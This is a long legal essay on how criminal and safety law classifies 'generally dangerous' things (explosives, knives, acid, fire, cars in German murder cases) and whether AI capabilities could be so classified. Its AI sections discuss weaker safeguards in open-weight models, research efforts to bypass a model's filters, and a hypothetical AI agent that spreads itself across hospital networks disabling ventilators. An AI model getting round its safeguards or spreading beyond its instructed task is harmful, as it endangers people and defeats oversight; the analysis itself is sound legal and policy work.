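# Generally dangerous means in criminal and safety law, and whether AI capabilities can be classified as such

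## What it means for the law to call something generally dangerous

In criminal and safety law, a generally dangerous thing is one that can harm an indefinite number of people, whom its user may not know and may be unable to spare. Explosives and disease-causing organisms are the standard examples, and a motor vehicle can become one. Legislators, regulators and courts treat such things specially, for example by imposing heavier sentences, requiring licences, or holding people liable for accidents that were nobody's fault. German murder law has a fixed term, *gemeingefährliches Mittel* (generally dangerous means), for a means of attack whose reach the attacker cannot limit. American and British lawmakers have mostly written separate statutes for particular dangers, such as explosives and acid. Whether AI capabilities can be classified as generally dangerous is now a question because some AI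 models can find security holes in software, or assist with biological research, well enough to help a person who means harm.

US law regulates explosives such as dynamite before anyone misuses them, so its rules apply even to people who have hurt nobody. The 1970 explosives statute, reprinted in *Federal Explosives Law and Regulations* (2012) by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), requires a licence to import, manufacture or deal in explosives. A quarry owner who only wants to blast rock needs a permit. ATF runs background checks on the people in charge and on employees who will handle the material. Applicants must have storage that meets federal standards, and licensees must report a theft within 24 hours of discovering it. Congress wrote at the start of the statute that it did not mean to burden lawful mining, farming or industry more than necessary. The lawful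 trade is large, with slightly less than 3.2 billion pounds of explosives consumed in the US in 2022 and 9,309 licence and permit holders, according to ATF's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

A kitchen knife can also kill, but British adults can buy one at a supermarket and keep it at home. According to the UK government's guidance page *Selling, buying and carrying knives and weapons*, the offences concern what people do with knives. It is illegal to carry most knives in public without a "good reason", to sell most of them to anyone under 18, and to use any knife in a threatening way. An adult who carries one illegally faces up to four years in prison.

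The British side of this contrast may soon change. In *World leading licensing scheme for knife sellers* (2026), the Home Office announced plans on 25 November 2026 to license businesses and private sellers of knives. The scheme would cover everything from butter knives to machetes, the Russian daily Kommersant reported in *Британия будет лицензировать продажу любых ножей ради борьбы с преступностью* (2026). Shops would need a three-year licence, supermarket chains would need one for each store, and the police would check applicants for convictions. The plan is not yet law. The reason for it is a rise in knife crime, which Kommersant puts at 49% over the decade, rather than any change in the harm a table knife can do.

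### Hazard and risk

Safety regulators have separate words for the harm a thing can do and the chance that it will. OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm" and a risk as a function of the level of the hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm. *Hazard and Risk*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, gives the example of water on a floor, which is a slipping hazard. Putting a barrier across the doorway reduces the risk, but the hazard remains. Similarly, locking dynamite in a magazine reduces the risk because fewer people can get at it, though it would explode just as violently.

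Definitions of "hazard" differ slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm, which seems to leave out objects. OPSS also counts products and substances as hazards. This wider definition is more useful for laws about dynamite.

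OPSS adds that the level of a hazard depends on both how severe the harm would be and how far it would extend, for instance how many people it could affect. Calling something *generally* dangerous is mostly a claim about extent. The knife and the dynamite differ little in severity, since either can kill, but a knife's user harms one person at a time and chooses that person, while a charge set off in a crowded street harms whoever is nearby.

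A legislator can base a rule on either hazard or risk. A rule about hazard is comparatively easy to apply, because an inspector can examine the substance without knowing anything about its owner, and it applies before any harm occurs. But it restricts a farmer who wants to remove a tree stump as well as a bomber. A rule about risk can exempt the farmer, but somebody then has to find out who holds the substance, where and why, and those facts change from week to week. Congress combined the two for explosives. The statute covers a material because it is hazardous, and the licensing and storage rules then lower the risk.

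### What a label can attach to, and what it can do

"Dangerous" can describe a thing, a use of a thing, an activity or a person. The explosives statute has provisions of each kind, and all of them can apply to the same stick of dynamite. The statute names dynamite in its definition of explosives. It adds ten years to the sentence of anyone who uses an explosive to commit a federal felony, or twenty on a second conviction, and the court cannot grant probation or let the two terms run concurrently. Dealing in explosives requires a licence. The statute also bars some people, including fugitives and anyone convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, from possessing explosives that have moved in interstate commerce, however carefully they would handle them.

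Under the law of England and Wales, one object can move between these categories. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Offensive Weapons, Knife Crime Practical Guidance* distinguishes between articles made to injure people, articles adapted for injury, such as a deliberately broken bottle, and ordinary articles that the carrier intends to use for injury. An article made for injury is an offensive weapon in itself, but a penknife becomes one only if its carrier intends to injure someone with it. Even a stabbing does not prove that the person was carrying the penknife for that purpose, since they may have been carrying it lawfully and then used it in the moment.

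The legal effect of calling something dangerous depends a good deal on whether the label applies to a use or a thing. When it applies to a use, it mostly matters after someone has committed a crime, as an aggravating factor that makes the crime more serious. A label on a thing can apply earlier, by making possession an offence in itself. Britain did this with acid. According to the government's *Statutory guidance* to the Offensive Weapons Act 2019, having a corrosive substance in a public place is a crime unless the carrier can prove a good reason or lawful authority. The prosecution does not have to show that anyone was hurt or even threatened.

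Licensing applies even earlier, at the point of sale or manufacture, and usually brings continuing duties. American explosives makers must supply samples and details of chemical composition when the Attorney General demands them, and must put a detectable chemical marker in plastic explosives. Strict liability allows a dangerous activity such as blasting to continue, but the civil courts make the person who carries it on pay for the harm it causes, even if they took reasonable care.

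### Five questions for any dangerous-things rule

Rules this different can be compared by asking the same questions about each: what the label covers, what test decides whether something falls under it, who applies that test, what follows from the label, and how the label can be removed. The answers are quite different for the two opening examples.

| Question | Dynamite, US federal law | Kitchen knife, current UK law |
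|---|---|---|
| What does the label cover? | The material, plus certain uses, businesses and people | Carrying in public, sale to under-18s, threatening use |
| By what test? | Primary or common purpose is to function by explosion | Place, reason, buyer's age, conduct |
| Who decides? | Congress by statute; the Attorney General through a list | Parliament sets the offences; a court judges the reason |
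| What follows? | Licences, permits, storage duties, longer sentences | Up to four years in prison for illegal carrying, an unlimited fine, or both |
| How does it come off? | Congress would have to amend the definition | The knife has no standing label to remove |

Laws also differ in how a classification can be changed or challenged. The Attorney General must revise the list of explosives at least once a year, but could not exempt dynamite this way, because Congress wrote it into the definition itself. The British list of corrosive products that shops may not sell to minors is more flexible, because the Act allows substances and concentrations to be added, removed or modified without a new statute. An American who is denied an explosives permit can demand a hearing, and after that has sixty days to petition a federal court of appeals.

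### Models, capabilities and safeguards

An AI model here means a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. The security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) describes it in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* as numerical weights in an interconnected structure. A user's text enters the first layer of weights, each layer processes the output of the one before, and a response comes out at the end. The weights are often random at first, and training adjusts them step by step. For a language model, the first stage of training amounts to predicting the next word across a very large amount of text. A smaller second stage, fine-tuning, adapts the model to a particular job, such as conversation.

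Anyone who has a model's weights has the model. If the model is closed, the developer keeps the weights secret and customers send requests to machines it controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and train it further. Rescorla points out that publication is irreversible in practice because nobody can recall the copies.

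A capability is something a model can be made to do, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues add that it includes how competently the model performs the task, and under what conditions. Developers do not add capabilities one at a time, and some develop without anyone intending them. The AI company Anthropic reported in June 2026 that it had never explicitly trained its newest models to predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The models still did better at this than specialised protein models. The skill is useful for gene therapy and could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

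Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a model's capabilities. The two main techniques Rescorla describes are training the model to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. A developer can also limit who has access. Like the barrier across the wet floor, these measures lower the risk without removing the hazard. Safeguards are weaker with open weights, since a user can run the model without the filters and retrain it until it stops refusing. "Uncensored" versions of popular open models already circulate widely.

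Finding software flaws is a capability that the law has difficulty classifying because it is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Most large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider break in. When a model finds one of these, the program's maintainer can use the finding to write a repair, and a criminal can use it to write an attack. Defenders have already benefited. About 150 organisations received an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model from April 2026, and TechSpot reported that they had found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. Rescorla nonetheless thinks that attackers have the advantage for now, because they can find the same flaws with similar tools and strike before the repairs are in place. Mozilla's discovery of 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser is weak evidence against this view, since Mozilla had early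 access to Mythos and the harm a capability does depends partly on who gets it first.

A lawmaker who wanted to label all this as dangerous could apply the label to three different things, and two products that Anthropic released together in June 2026 show how they differ. Claude Fable 5 is for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 is for a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When a Fable user asks about certain subjects, including cybersecurity, a filter passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

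A label on *the model* would be the simplest to write, because it would only need to name the model. If the label attached to the weights, it would cover both Fable and Mythos, along with the drug design and routine programming that the same weights make possible. A competitor's equally capable model would not be covered until someone named it too.

A label on *the capability* would cover every model that can find and exploit flaws at some stated level, whoever built it. AI companies' own safety policies already work roughly like this, with capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. It would be a hazard label, much like the one on dynamite. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because harm also depends on who the attackers are and how well their targets defend themselves. Whether Fable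 "has" the capability depends on how much weight the lawmaker gives to its safeguards. Its weights contain the capability, but the filters kept it from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks in Anthropic's tests, which involved no attempt to get around them. In separate work, a bounty programme of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal method of getting around the filters, while the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible.

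The remaining option is to label *the use*, as knife law mostly does. But a maintainer and a thief can ask for the flaw in a piece of code in the same words, so neither the model nor its filters can reliably distinguish the uses from the words alone. Anthropic instead restricted who could use Mythos 5. In collaboration with the US government, it limited access to existing partners, and it planned a programme through which other security organisations could apply. A quarry owner gets dynamite in a similar way, except that a public official decides the application and a court can review a refusal.

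## Fire, bombs and cars as generally dangerous means in murder law

German judges decide whether a means was generally dangerous only after someone has used it to kill or tried to. Under Section 211 of the German Criminal Code, an intentional killing is murder (*Mord*) if the killer's method or motive has one of several especially grave features. Killing "with generally dangerous means" is one of these features. Others include treachery, which roughly means exploiting a victim's lack of suspicion, and greed or other base motives. An intentional killing with none of these features is manslaughter (*Totschlag*).

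The difference between murder and manslaughter matters mainly for the sentence. Murder carries mandatory life imprisonment, though judges can impose less for an attempted murder or for a killer whose self-control was badly impaired. For manslaughter, they can impose life only in especially serious cases. Cavan (2026) explains in *Die Einbeziehung von Mehrfachtötungen in das Merkmal der gemeingefährlichen Mittel*, a seminar paper from the University of Tübingen, that German courts try to read the features that make a killing murder narrowly because the penalty is otherwise so rigid.

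The present list of features dates from 1941. Before that, murder was a killing "with deliberation", a test that courts had found hard to apply. The new list drew on an 1893 draft by the jurist Carl Stooss, whose definition of murder included killing by poison, explosives or fire. Section 211 instead uses a general term, so judges can apply it to things that nobody had in mind in 1941, but they have to decide in each case whether it fits.

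### The test in full

Germany's highest court for criminal appeals, the Federal Court of Justice (*Bundesgerichtshof*, BGH), has used much the same test since at least 1986. According to the BGH (2021), a killer uses generally dangerous means if, in the concrete situation, the means can endanger the life or limb of an indefinite number of people because the killer does not control how far the danger spreads. Judges must consider how the means was likely to work in that situation, given the offender's abilities and intentions, and not only how dangerous it is in the abstract. The court justifies the heavier punishment by the special ruthlessness of people who pursue their goal by creating incalculable dangers for others.

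The test also has a mental element. The killer must know, or at least seriously think, that the effects are beyond control and could endanger an indefinite number of people, and must want or accept that wider danger. Several of the convictions below failed on this point.

Commentators usually cite fire, explosives, radiation, poisons and pathogens as examples of generally dangerous means, but none of them qualifies automatically. In his 2021 case note *Tötung mit gemeingefährlichen Mitteln*, the law professor Arndt Sinn imagines someone who burns down a detached house in a remote area, far from neighbours and any fire brigade, to kill everyone inside. Although the arsonist cannot control the fire within the house, Sinn does not consider this killing with generally dangerous means, because the location confines the danger to the occupants.

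The offender's abilities and intentions matter because they affect control over the means. A demolition expert who kills one person with a small charge, after checking that nobody else is within range, may have contained the danger, but an amateur who uses the same charge in a block of flats probably has not. In its 2017 verdict in a street-race case, discussed below, the Berlin regional court summarised the question as whether the offender controlled the means well enough to rule out danger to others.

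Those further people do not have to be hurt, or even present. LG Berlin (2017) gives the example of a petrol bomb thrown into a room where only the occupant happens to be. It is enough that others could have been there. The court also accepted a commentator's view that danger to three people besides the direct victim is sufficient. "An indefinite number" can therefore be fairly small, although the number alone is not decisive if the killer could limit who was at risk.

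Finally, the killer has to actively use the dangerous means. Merely taking advantage of an existing danger does not satisfy the feature, according to Cavan, and most lawyers therefore also reject it for killing by omission. Pushing a person into a house that someone else set on fire would presumably not satisfy the feature either.

### Fires in occupied houses

Arson in an inhabited building is a typical use of generally dangerous means, yet three panels of the BGH have disagreed about how much a trial court must prove. In January 2018 a man who was unhappy with his accommodation in a house for refugees set fire to a blanket on his bed, shut the door and left. Nine people lived there. He knew that two of them were on his floor and expected at least one more to be in the attic. All three escaped, two of them with smoke poisoning. The regional court convicted him of three counts of attempted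 murder and imposed a youth sentence of six years and ten months.

The BGH's fifth criminal panel upheld the conviction in April 2020. According to the passages Sinn quotes, the judges reasoned that an arsonist usually cannot control which residents, visitors or firefighters enter the danger area before the fire is out. They added that in a built-up area the fire may also spread to other houses. They considered it irrelevant that the danger was confined to one building, since every danger has some local limit. They thought all this was obvious to any sensible offender, so trial courts would not normally need to give lengthy reasons for finding that the arsonist had realised it.

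The second panel had been more demanding a few months earlier. In a case about a house fire meant to kill the occupants, it rejected the feature because nothing in the verdict showed that the defendant had expected and accepted danger to anyone besides the three residents. Sinn thinks the two panels were closer than they appeared, because both required the defendant to know the circumstances that made the fire generally dangerous. They differed over whether everyday knowledge about fires was enough to prove that the defendant knew them, and Sinn sides with the fifth panel.

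In 2021 the first panel decided the case of an 84-year-old woman who lived with her ex-husband, who wanted her to leave the house. She weighed 31 kilograms, had severely impaired sight and suffered from mild to moderate dementia. After a quarrel, while he was on the phone to the emergency services, she threw petrol towards him and then a lit match. He died. The nearest houses were ten to fifteen metres away, and a firefighter who carried out the body inhaled some smoke. The regional court in Konstanz had convicted her of murder and sentenced her to eleven years.

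The BGH quashed the verdict because the woman had wanted only her former husband's death, and the regional court had not shown that she expected and accepted danger to neighbours or firefighters. The trial judges had argued that the danger to firefighters would be obvious to any sensible offender. The fifth panel's reasoning was nearly the same, but the first panel held that it was inadequate because it did not address what this woman had imagined. Her dementia partly explains the difference, but the rulings leave unclear when a court may infer an offender's knowledge from what most people know, even for a danger as familiar as fire.

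### Stones and cars

The BGH (2005) held that even a means that is by nature harmless to the public can be generally dangerous if it is apt to endanger others in the specific situation, and it cited an older ruling about a stone thrown into dense traffic. This makes sense because even if a stone dropped from a motorway bridge hits only one car, the driver could swerve into others, and the thrower cannot control which ones. The result could be different at night with a single car on the road. LG Berlin refers to a 2007 ruling that excludes the feature where the crash could only have happened out of range of other road users.

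In the 2005 case, a 63-year-old man who had drunk heavily and quarrelled with his partner drove a Chevrolet Camaro across two full café terraces and the pavements between them, covering 86 metres at no more than 37 km/h. He injured seven people, including a seven-year-old girl and a man whom the car dragged for 20 metres. The BGH said expressly that a car is not generally dangerous by nature, but it agreed that this was attempted murder with generally dangerous means, because the driver could not calculate who would be in his way or how many people he would hit. The court also upheld the six-year sentence, though it called it very mild.

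A year later the court decided a case about a man who drove an unlit car the wrong way along a motorway at night, intending to kill himself. According to LG Berlin, he accepted that the occupants of an oncoming car would die. He hit a car carrying six people, three of whom died. The BGH found that he had no control over which people, or how many, his driving would hit. The case involved one car and one collision, so a means can evidently be generally dangerous without endangering a crowd.

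In February 2020, a driver attacked the carnival parade in Volkmarsen. He drove through a gap between two police cars, accelerated to at least 50 km/h and steered at people in the parade. He injured 88, and one more person jumped clear. The BGH (2022) upheld his conviction on 89 counts of attempted murder and his life sentence. The court considered the car generally dangerous because of the risk to people beside its path. The impact threw beer bottles, a rubbish bin and other people through the air, and the driver knew that he could not control whom they would hit.

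German judges call such people chance victims (*Zufallsopfer*). The court needed chance victims because it held that the driver had individually chosen the people in front of the car by steering at them. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the café case, where the driver also steered deliberately into groups of people but the court regarded all of them as a random collection.

Other legal systems have used wording that can cover conduct more directly. East Germany's criminal code referred to generally dangerous "means or methods", and article 105 of the Russian Criminal Code makes killing by a "generally dangerous method" an aggravated form of murder. The Russian wording fits the café driver's case fairly well, since his car was ordinary and the danger came from the way he drove it. West German and later all-German courts have reached much the same result by interpreting "means" according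 to the situation.

### The Kurfürstendamm race

The best-known German case about a deadly street race ended without a finding of generally dangerous means. At about half past midnight on 1 February 2016, two men, called H. and N. in the judgments, raced through central Berlin, mostly along the Kurfürstendamm. H. drove through a red light at 160 to 170 km/h, where the limit was 50. He hit a Jeep that had a green light and killed its driver.

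LG Berlin convicted both men of murder in 2017, and generally dangerous means was the only murder feature it accepted. The court described debris scattered over 60 to 70 metres and three witnesses less than 50 metres from the collision. The Jeep might have held four or five people, and other cars might have followed it across the junction. The judges thought it obvious that the racers were aware of such dangers. The BGH quashed the verdict in March 2018 on grounds concerning intent to kill.

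A different chamber of the regional court tried the men again and convicted them of murder in 2019, this time finding treachery, base motives and generally dangerous means. The BGH (2020) accepted the first two features for H. and rejected the third. It agreed that wider consequences were likely at such speeds. But the regional court had merely asserted that H. was aware of them, and it had also found that he did not expect what happened after the first impact, when N.'s car hit a raised flower bed and flew several metres through the air. Given that finding, the BGH could not see how H. had recognised and accepted an uncontrolled spread of danger.

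The court upheld H.'s murder conviction and life sentence because one murder feature is enough for a murder conviction. It quashed N.'s conviction and ordered a new trial because there was insufficient proof that the two men had jointly decided to kill. The Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) later found that convicting a racer of intentional killing on such reasoning did not violate the constitutional requirement that criminal law be definite.

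A car driven at 37 km/h qualified in the café case, while H.'s car, at more than four times that speed, did not. The drivers' states of mind explain the difference. The café driver aimed at terraces full of people, so there was little doubt that he accepted danger to many of them. H. wanted to win a race, and what he foresaw about a collision had to be inferred from the evidence. The ruling does not exclude street racing from the feature in general, and a verdict with a consistent account of what the driver expected might well survive an appeal.

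### Killing several chosen people

The feature becomes controversial when a killer wants everyone within range to die. The BGH does not apply it to a "simple" multiple killing, in which the offender targets several individually chosen victims and does not also accept harm to chance victims. The BGH (2023) repeated this in the case of a man who drove through the pedestrian zone of Trier in December 2020, killing five people. The regional court had found that he aimed at each of 24 victims individually. The appeal judges advised that these findings did not sufficiently support the feature, because the regional court had not discussed whether he also had danger to an indefinite number of others in mind. They sent the case back mainly because of errors in the assessment of his criminal responsibility.

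Cavan illustrates the problem with two bombings of a busy, free-standing pub. In the first, the bomber wants to kill one guest and accepts the danger to the rest. This is undisputedly killing with generally dangerous means. In the second, the bomber uses the same bomb but wants to kill every guest, and nobody outside is in danger. Under the BGH's approach, this does not count as killing with generally dangerous means. The same number of people may die in the same way, but the bomber who intended to kill more of them cannot be convicted of murder on this ground.

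There is some logic in the BGH's position. If the feature punishes people for losing control over a danger, then a killer who has precisely the intended effect on precisely the intended victims has done something else. It also fits the courts' general wish to keep murder narrow. But it makes the classification of a bomb depend on the bomber's wishes, and a defendant has an incentive to claim afterwards that he meant to kill everybody. The fifth panel expressed doubts about this result in the refugee-housing case without settling the question. (Cavan says that it denied the feature there, but Sinn's account of the ruling shows that it upheld it.)

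Sinn separates the two questions. Whether the means was generally dangerous depends on objective facts, such as the distance to other buildings and whether firefighters would come. The killer must know those facts, but choosing the victims does not change them. The criminal lawyer Wolfgang Mitsch, whose work Cavan discusses, takes the victim's perspective and asks whether the victim would also have died at a more distant spot among uninvolved people, because the destructive force extended that far. This test avoids treating a bomber more leniently for wanting more deaths, but it is hard to apply because Mitsch does not say how distant the spot should be. Cavan finds his approach the most persuasive in light of the feature's purpose, but on balance still rejects applying the feature to multiple killings.

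Sinn's position is stronger, at least for fires and bombs. It explains why the lonely house differs from a house in a street, and it doesn't require a court to find out how many deaths the arsonist hoped for. The dispute has limited effects on sentencing, because treachery may still make such a killing murder, and a court can also impose life imprisonment for especially serious manslaughter or for arson causing death. Expert groups proposed in 2008 and 2015 to add the killing of several people to the murder provision, but neither reform went through.

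### Public-danger crimes

The German Criminal Code also uses "generally dangerous" in the heading of chapter 28, which covers arson, causing explosions, poisoning water supplies or goods for public sale, and various dangers to road traffic. These are endangerment offences, meaning crimes of creating danger whether or not harm follows. They allow the state to punish an arsonist who never intended to hurt anyone.

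For some endangerment offences, prosecutors must prove *concrete* danger. A driver who ignores a red light commits the offence of endangering road traffic only if this actually endangers another person or valuable property. H. was guilty of this offence as well as murder. For *abstract* endangerment offences, the law presumes the danger from the act. A person who sets fire to a home commits aggravated arson even if all the residents are on holiday, since homes usually have people in them and an arsonist can rarely be sure that a home is empty.

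Cavan argues convincingly that something "generally dangerous" under chapter 28 is not necessarily a generally dangerous means under section 211. In the chapter heading, the phrase only groups offences that typically threaten many people, and most of them do not require danger to an indefinite number. Danger to a single cyclist can be enough for the traffic offence. In murder law, the phrase is part of the definition of the crime, so the prosecution has to prove on the facts that the means was generally dangerous.

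The murder feature also falls somewhere between concrete and abstract endangerment. A court has to decide what the means *could* have done in that place at that time. It cannot presume the danger from the fact that the killer used fire, as Sinn's lonely house shows, but it does not have to find particular people who narrowly escaped, as the petrol-bomb example shows. Because the test considers both the means' capacity to harm and the surroundings, it is neither purely about hazard nor purely about risk, in the terms of the previous section.

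### An AI agent in a hospital network

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a series of steps by itself, such as searching a network and running commands on the computers it finds. Suppose someone wants to kill one patient who depends on a ventilator. The attacker instructs an agent to enter the hospital's network and stop the ventilator. The patient dies, but the agent also copies itself from computer to computer, reaches other hospitals, and disables equipment there.

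These facts clearly establish an intentional killing. The attacker also deployed the agent, which satisfies the requirement of active use. That requirement would not be met if the attacker had only noticed somebody else's agent spreading through the hospital and left the patient connected to a vulnerable machine.

It is less certain that software is a "means". A defence lawyer would probably argue that it is not, because the standard examples are physical and German courts cannot extend a criminal provision beyond its wording to a defendant's disadvantage. This objection seems weak, because section 211 does not mention physical objects and the test concerns danger to life and limb, which a stopped ventilator clearly creates.

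Danger to an indefinite number of people depends on what the agent can reach. This element is present if the networks control ventilators and infusion pumps, and probably absent if the agent can only get into billing computers outside the one ward. Hospital patients resemble the residents in the refugee-housing case because they come and go, and the attacker cannot control who is connected to a machine when it stops. The other patients are also chance victims, since the attacker wanted only one death, so the dispute about chosen victims does not arise. Mitsch's test would probably give the same answer, because moving the intended victim to another affected hospital would not have helped.

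The attacker's control over the agent depends on how they set it up. If an expert restricted it to one ventilator, prevented it from copying itself and tested those limits beforehand, it would resemble the demolition expert's small charge, and the feature would probably not apply. An agent that chooses its own route and copies itself onto machines unknown to its user is closer to fire. A stop command would help the defence only if it stopped every copy quickly enough to keep other patients safe.

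The agent's independence also raises the question of whose act the harm is. The lawyer Fabian Teichmann discusses a related problem in KriPoZ (2026), a German criminal-policy journal, in an article on compromised systems and the limits of attributing crimes to persons in digital space. There is little difficulty in attributing the intended victim's death to the attacker, who requested it. The other patients matter to the murder feature only as people in danger, so a court could apply it without first deciding whether the attacker is also guilty of killing them.

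Intent is the most doubtful element. The prosecution would have to prove that the attacker at least seriously considered it possible that the agent would spread out of control and endanger other patients, and accepted this. In the refugee-housing case, the BGH could rely on what every sensible person knows about burning houses, but there is no similar common knowledge about how an AI agent moves through a hospital network. An attacker who had asked for one machine to be stopped could say, perhaps truthfully, that they did not expect the agent to go further. After the Kurfürstendamm ruling, a court could not reject this claim simply by saying that the danger was obvious.

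Records could supply the missing proof. It would be strong evidence if they showed that the attacker told the agent to copy itself as widely as possible, or read and dismissed a warning from the agent. Without such evidence, a conviction for murder with generally dangerous means seems unlikely to survive an appeal. The attacker might still be guilty of murder through treachery or base motives, as H. was.

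Even a conviction would classify only this use of the agent. The hospital's security staff could still use the same model for defence, just as other people could still drive the model of car that was driven across the café terraces. The judgment would not put the AI model on a list, require its developer to obtain a licence or make it a crime to possess the weights. No procedure would be needed to remove the label, because the next court would have to judge the next attack on its own facts.

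## Explosives: classification by physical test, purpose and list

Regulators have to classify explosives in advance, usually without knowing who will end up with them, because hauliers, for example, need to know whether a substance is an explosive before they transport it. German judges, by contrast, can decide whether a killer used a dangerous means after seeing what the killer did with it. Regulators test how a substance behaves, ask what it is for, or publish a list. The results are not always what a chemist would expect. For example, petrol is not an explosive under either international transport rules or US licensing law, even though its vapour can explode.

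### Testing the substance and its package

The standard tests come from the United Nations' *Manual of Tests and Criteria* (2019). A UN committee of experts adopted the first version in 1984 and has updated it regularly since, most recently through an amendment to the eighth edition, UNECE's *Manual of Tests and Criteria* (2025). The Manual accompanies the UN's model rules for transport, which divide dangerous goods into nine classes and put explosives in Class 1. Depending on the sector, either an authority or the manufacturer classifies the product.

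The 2019 edition of the Manual has eight series of tests for classifying explosives. Testers first determine whether a product belongs in the explosives class and is stable enough to transport. They then assign it to one of six divisions according to the kind of danger it presents.

| Series | Question | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the substance have explosive properties? | Shock; heat and ignition in a closed container |
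| 2 | Is it too insensitive to count as an explosive? | Similar tests with less stringent criteria |
| 3 | Is it stable in the form tested? | Impact, friction, heat, flame |
| 4 | Is the article or package too unstable to transport? | Heat, dropping |
| 5 | Is it a very insensitive substance that could still explode in bulk? | Shock, heat, a large fire |
| 6 | What happens if a package explodes or burns? | One package, a stack, a bonfire |
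| 7 | Is it an extremely insensitive article? | Eleven types, including bullet impact and slow heating |
| 8 | Can an ammonium nitrate emulsion for blasting count as an oxidising substance instead? | Heat, shock, ignition in a closed container |

Purpose matters even in classification by physical test. The first question in the flow chart for the first stage is whether the manufacturer made the substance to produce a practical explosive or pyrotechnic effect. If so, testers skip series 1 and 2 and go straight to the stability tests. An industrial chemical made for another purpose can be excluded from the class if it is insensitive enough.

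The Manual uses hexanitrostilbene, a yellow-orange powder made as an explosive, as an example. Testers kept 100 grams at 75 °C for 48 hours, and it neither ignited nor visibly decomposed. It also passed the impact, friction and burning tests, so it was stable enough for the second stage. When they set off a detonator in a 50-kilogram drum of the powder, the drum exploded and left a crater, and a test with three drums had the same result. Virtually the whole load went off at once, which is called a mass explosion and puts a product in Division 1.1. Other divisions cover products whose main danger is, for example, flying fragments or fierce burning.

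Test series 4 and 6 apply to the product as offered for transport, including its packaging. According to the Manual, a relatively minor change to the packaging can turn a lesser hazard into a mass explosion hazard, so a new package design can count as a new product. A manufacturer whose substance fails the impact test may not ship it in that form, but may encapsulate or package it and test it again. EU chemicals rules, as published by REACH Online, similarly allow a different classification for explosives wetted or diluted to suppress their explosive properties.

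A substance that proves sensitive in series 2 can still fall outside the explosives class if nobody designed it to explode and the packaged product shows no hazardous effects in series 6. National authorities can also exclude a product based on test results and the definition of an explosive, although a paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, criticises the aviation version of this rule as unclear. Authorities also have discretion to drop, vary or add tests where this gives a more realistic assessment, since, according to the Manual, its procedures do not "unerringly" produce the right classification.

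*Class specific provisions*, from the international rail rules (RID), defines explosive substances as solids or liquids that can react to produce gas at a temperature, pressure and speed that can damage their surroundings. The definition excludes substances that are not themselves explosive but may form an explosive mixture of gas, vapour or dust. Petrol is therefore ruled out before any tests for explosives, though it is still dangerous to transport and is classified as a flammable liquid.

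### The purpose test and petrol

American licensing law reaches the same result by looking at a product's purpose. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* covers chemicals, mixtures and devices whose "primary or common purpose" is to work by exploding. This test concerns how the product works, so the user's motives are irrelevant. Dynamite used in a quarry falls under the definition because it breaks rock by exploding. Petrol and ammonium nitrate can also contribute to an explosion, but people normally buy them for other purposes, as fuel and fertiliser.

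Congress excluded such goods deliberately, as the Fifth Circuit explained in *United States of America v. Jeffrey Michael Lorence* (1983). Lorence was in financial trouble and had insured goods in a Texas brake shop. In 1981 he set a fire that caused a drum of petrol to explode and destroyed the building. He argued that his conviction for destroying a building with an explosive could not stand because petrol was not an "explosive".

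The appeals court rejected this because the statute has two definitions. The narrow one, based on purpose, governs licensing and storage. A much wider one applies to crimes such as Lorence's and covers any compound or mixture whose ingredients, proportions or packing mean that igniting it may cause an explosion. Petrol could meet the wider definition when someone used it in a way that made an explosion likely. The judges saw nothing odd in this, since Congress wanted to punish people who used petrol as an explosive without regulating all petrol as one.

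Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the wider definition covered spreading petrol to burn a building if nothing exploded, and the Lorence court did not need to decide. Congress dealt with the problem in 1982 by adding fire to the offence, so that prosecutors no longer had to prove that an arsonist had used an explosive. Legislators can evidently leave a common product out of a licensing scheme and still punish its misuse heavily, but they may have to revise the wording.

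### The annual list and the rocket hobbyists

A dealer can check whether a material is covered by looking at the list that ATF publishes each year. The list includes acetylides of heavy metals, dynamite, display fireworks and smokeless powder. Some entries include a physical limit, such as the entry for ammonium perchlorate with particles smaller than 15 microns.

The list is a guide to the statutory definition and does not replace it. ATF's *Commerce in Explosives; 2025 Annual List of Explosive Materials* (2025) describes the list as comprehensive but "not all-inclusive", so the law can cover an unlisted material that meets the definition. The list tends to change little from year to year. The 2025 list repeated the 2024 one, and the 2026 list is also unchanged, according to PRIA's *2026 Explosives List Drops With Zero Changes* (2026).

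Even a listed material's status as an explosive can be disputed. In 1971 ATF's predecessor included ammonium perchlorate composite propellant (APCP), a fuel hobbyists use to launch model rockets, on the first list. In 1999 two rocketry associations wrote to ATF that APCP does not function by explosion and that the agency had never published criteria for the list. ATF replied that APCP "deflagrates", meaning that it burns much faster than a candle but more slowly than a detonation, and counted this as functioning by explosion.

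The hobbyists sued, and in 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington found ATF's explanation inadequate (*Tripoli Rocketry Association, Inc. v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives*). The judgment is mostly about the words "much faster". ATF had not said how much faster was enough, how fast APCP burned in a hobby rocket, or how fast ordinary burning was. A reference work in the case file gave rates of about 4 to 102 millimetres per second for compounds containing APCP, while a textbook that ATF itself relied on put deflagration in the range of metres per second. The judges accepted that an agency might need a flexible range and room for expert judgement, but they wanted "some metric" for any material that Congress had not named in the statute.

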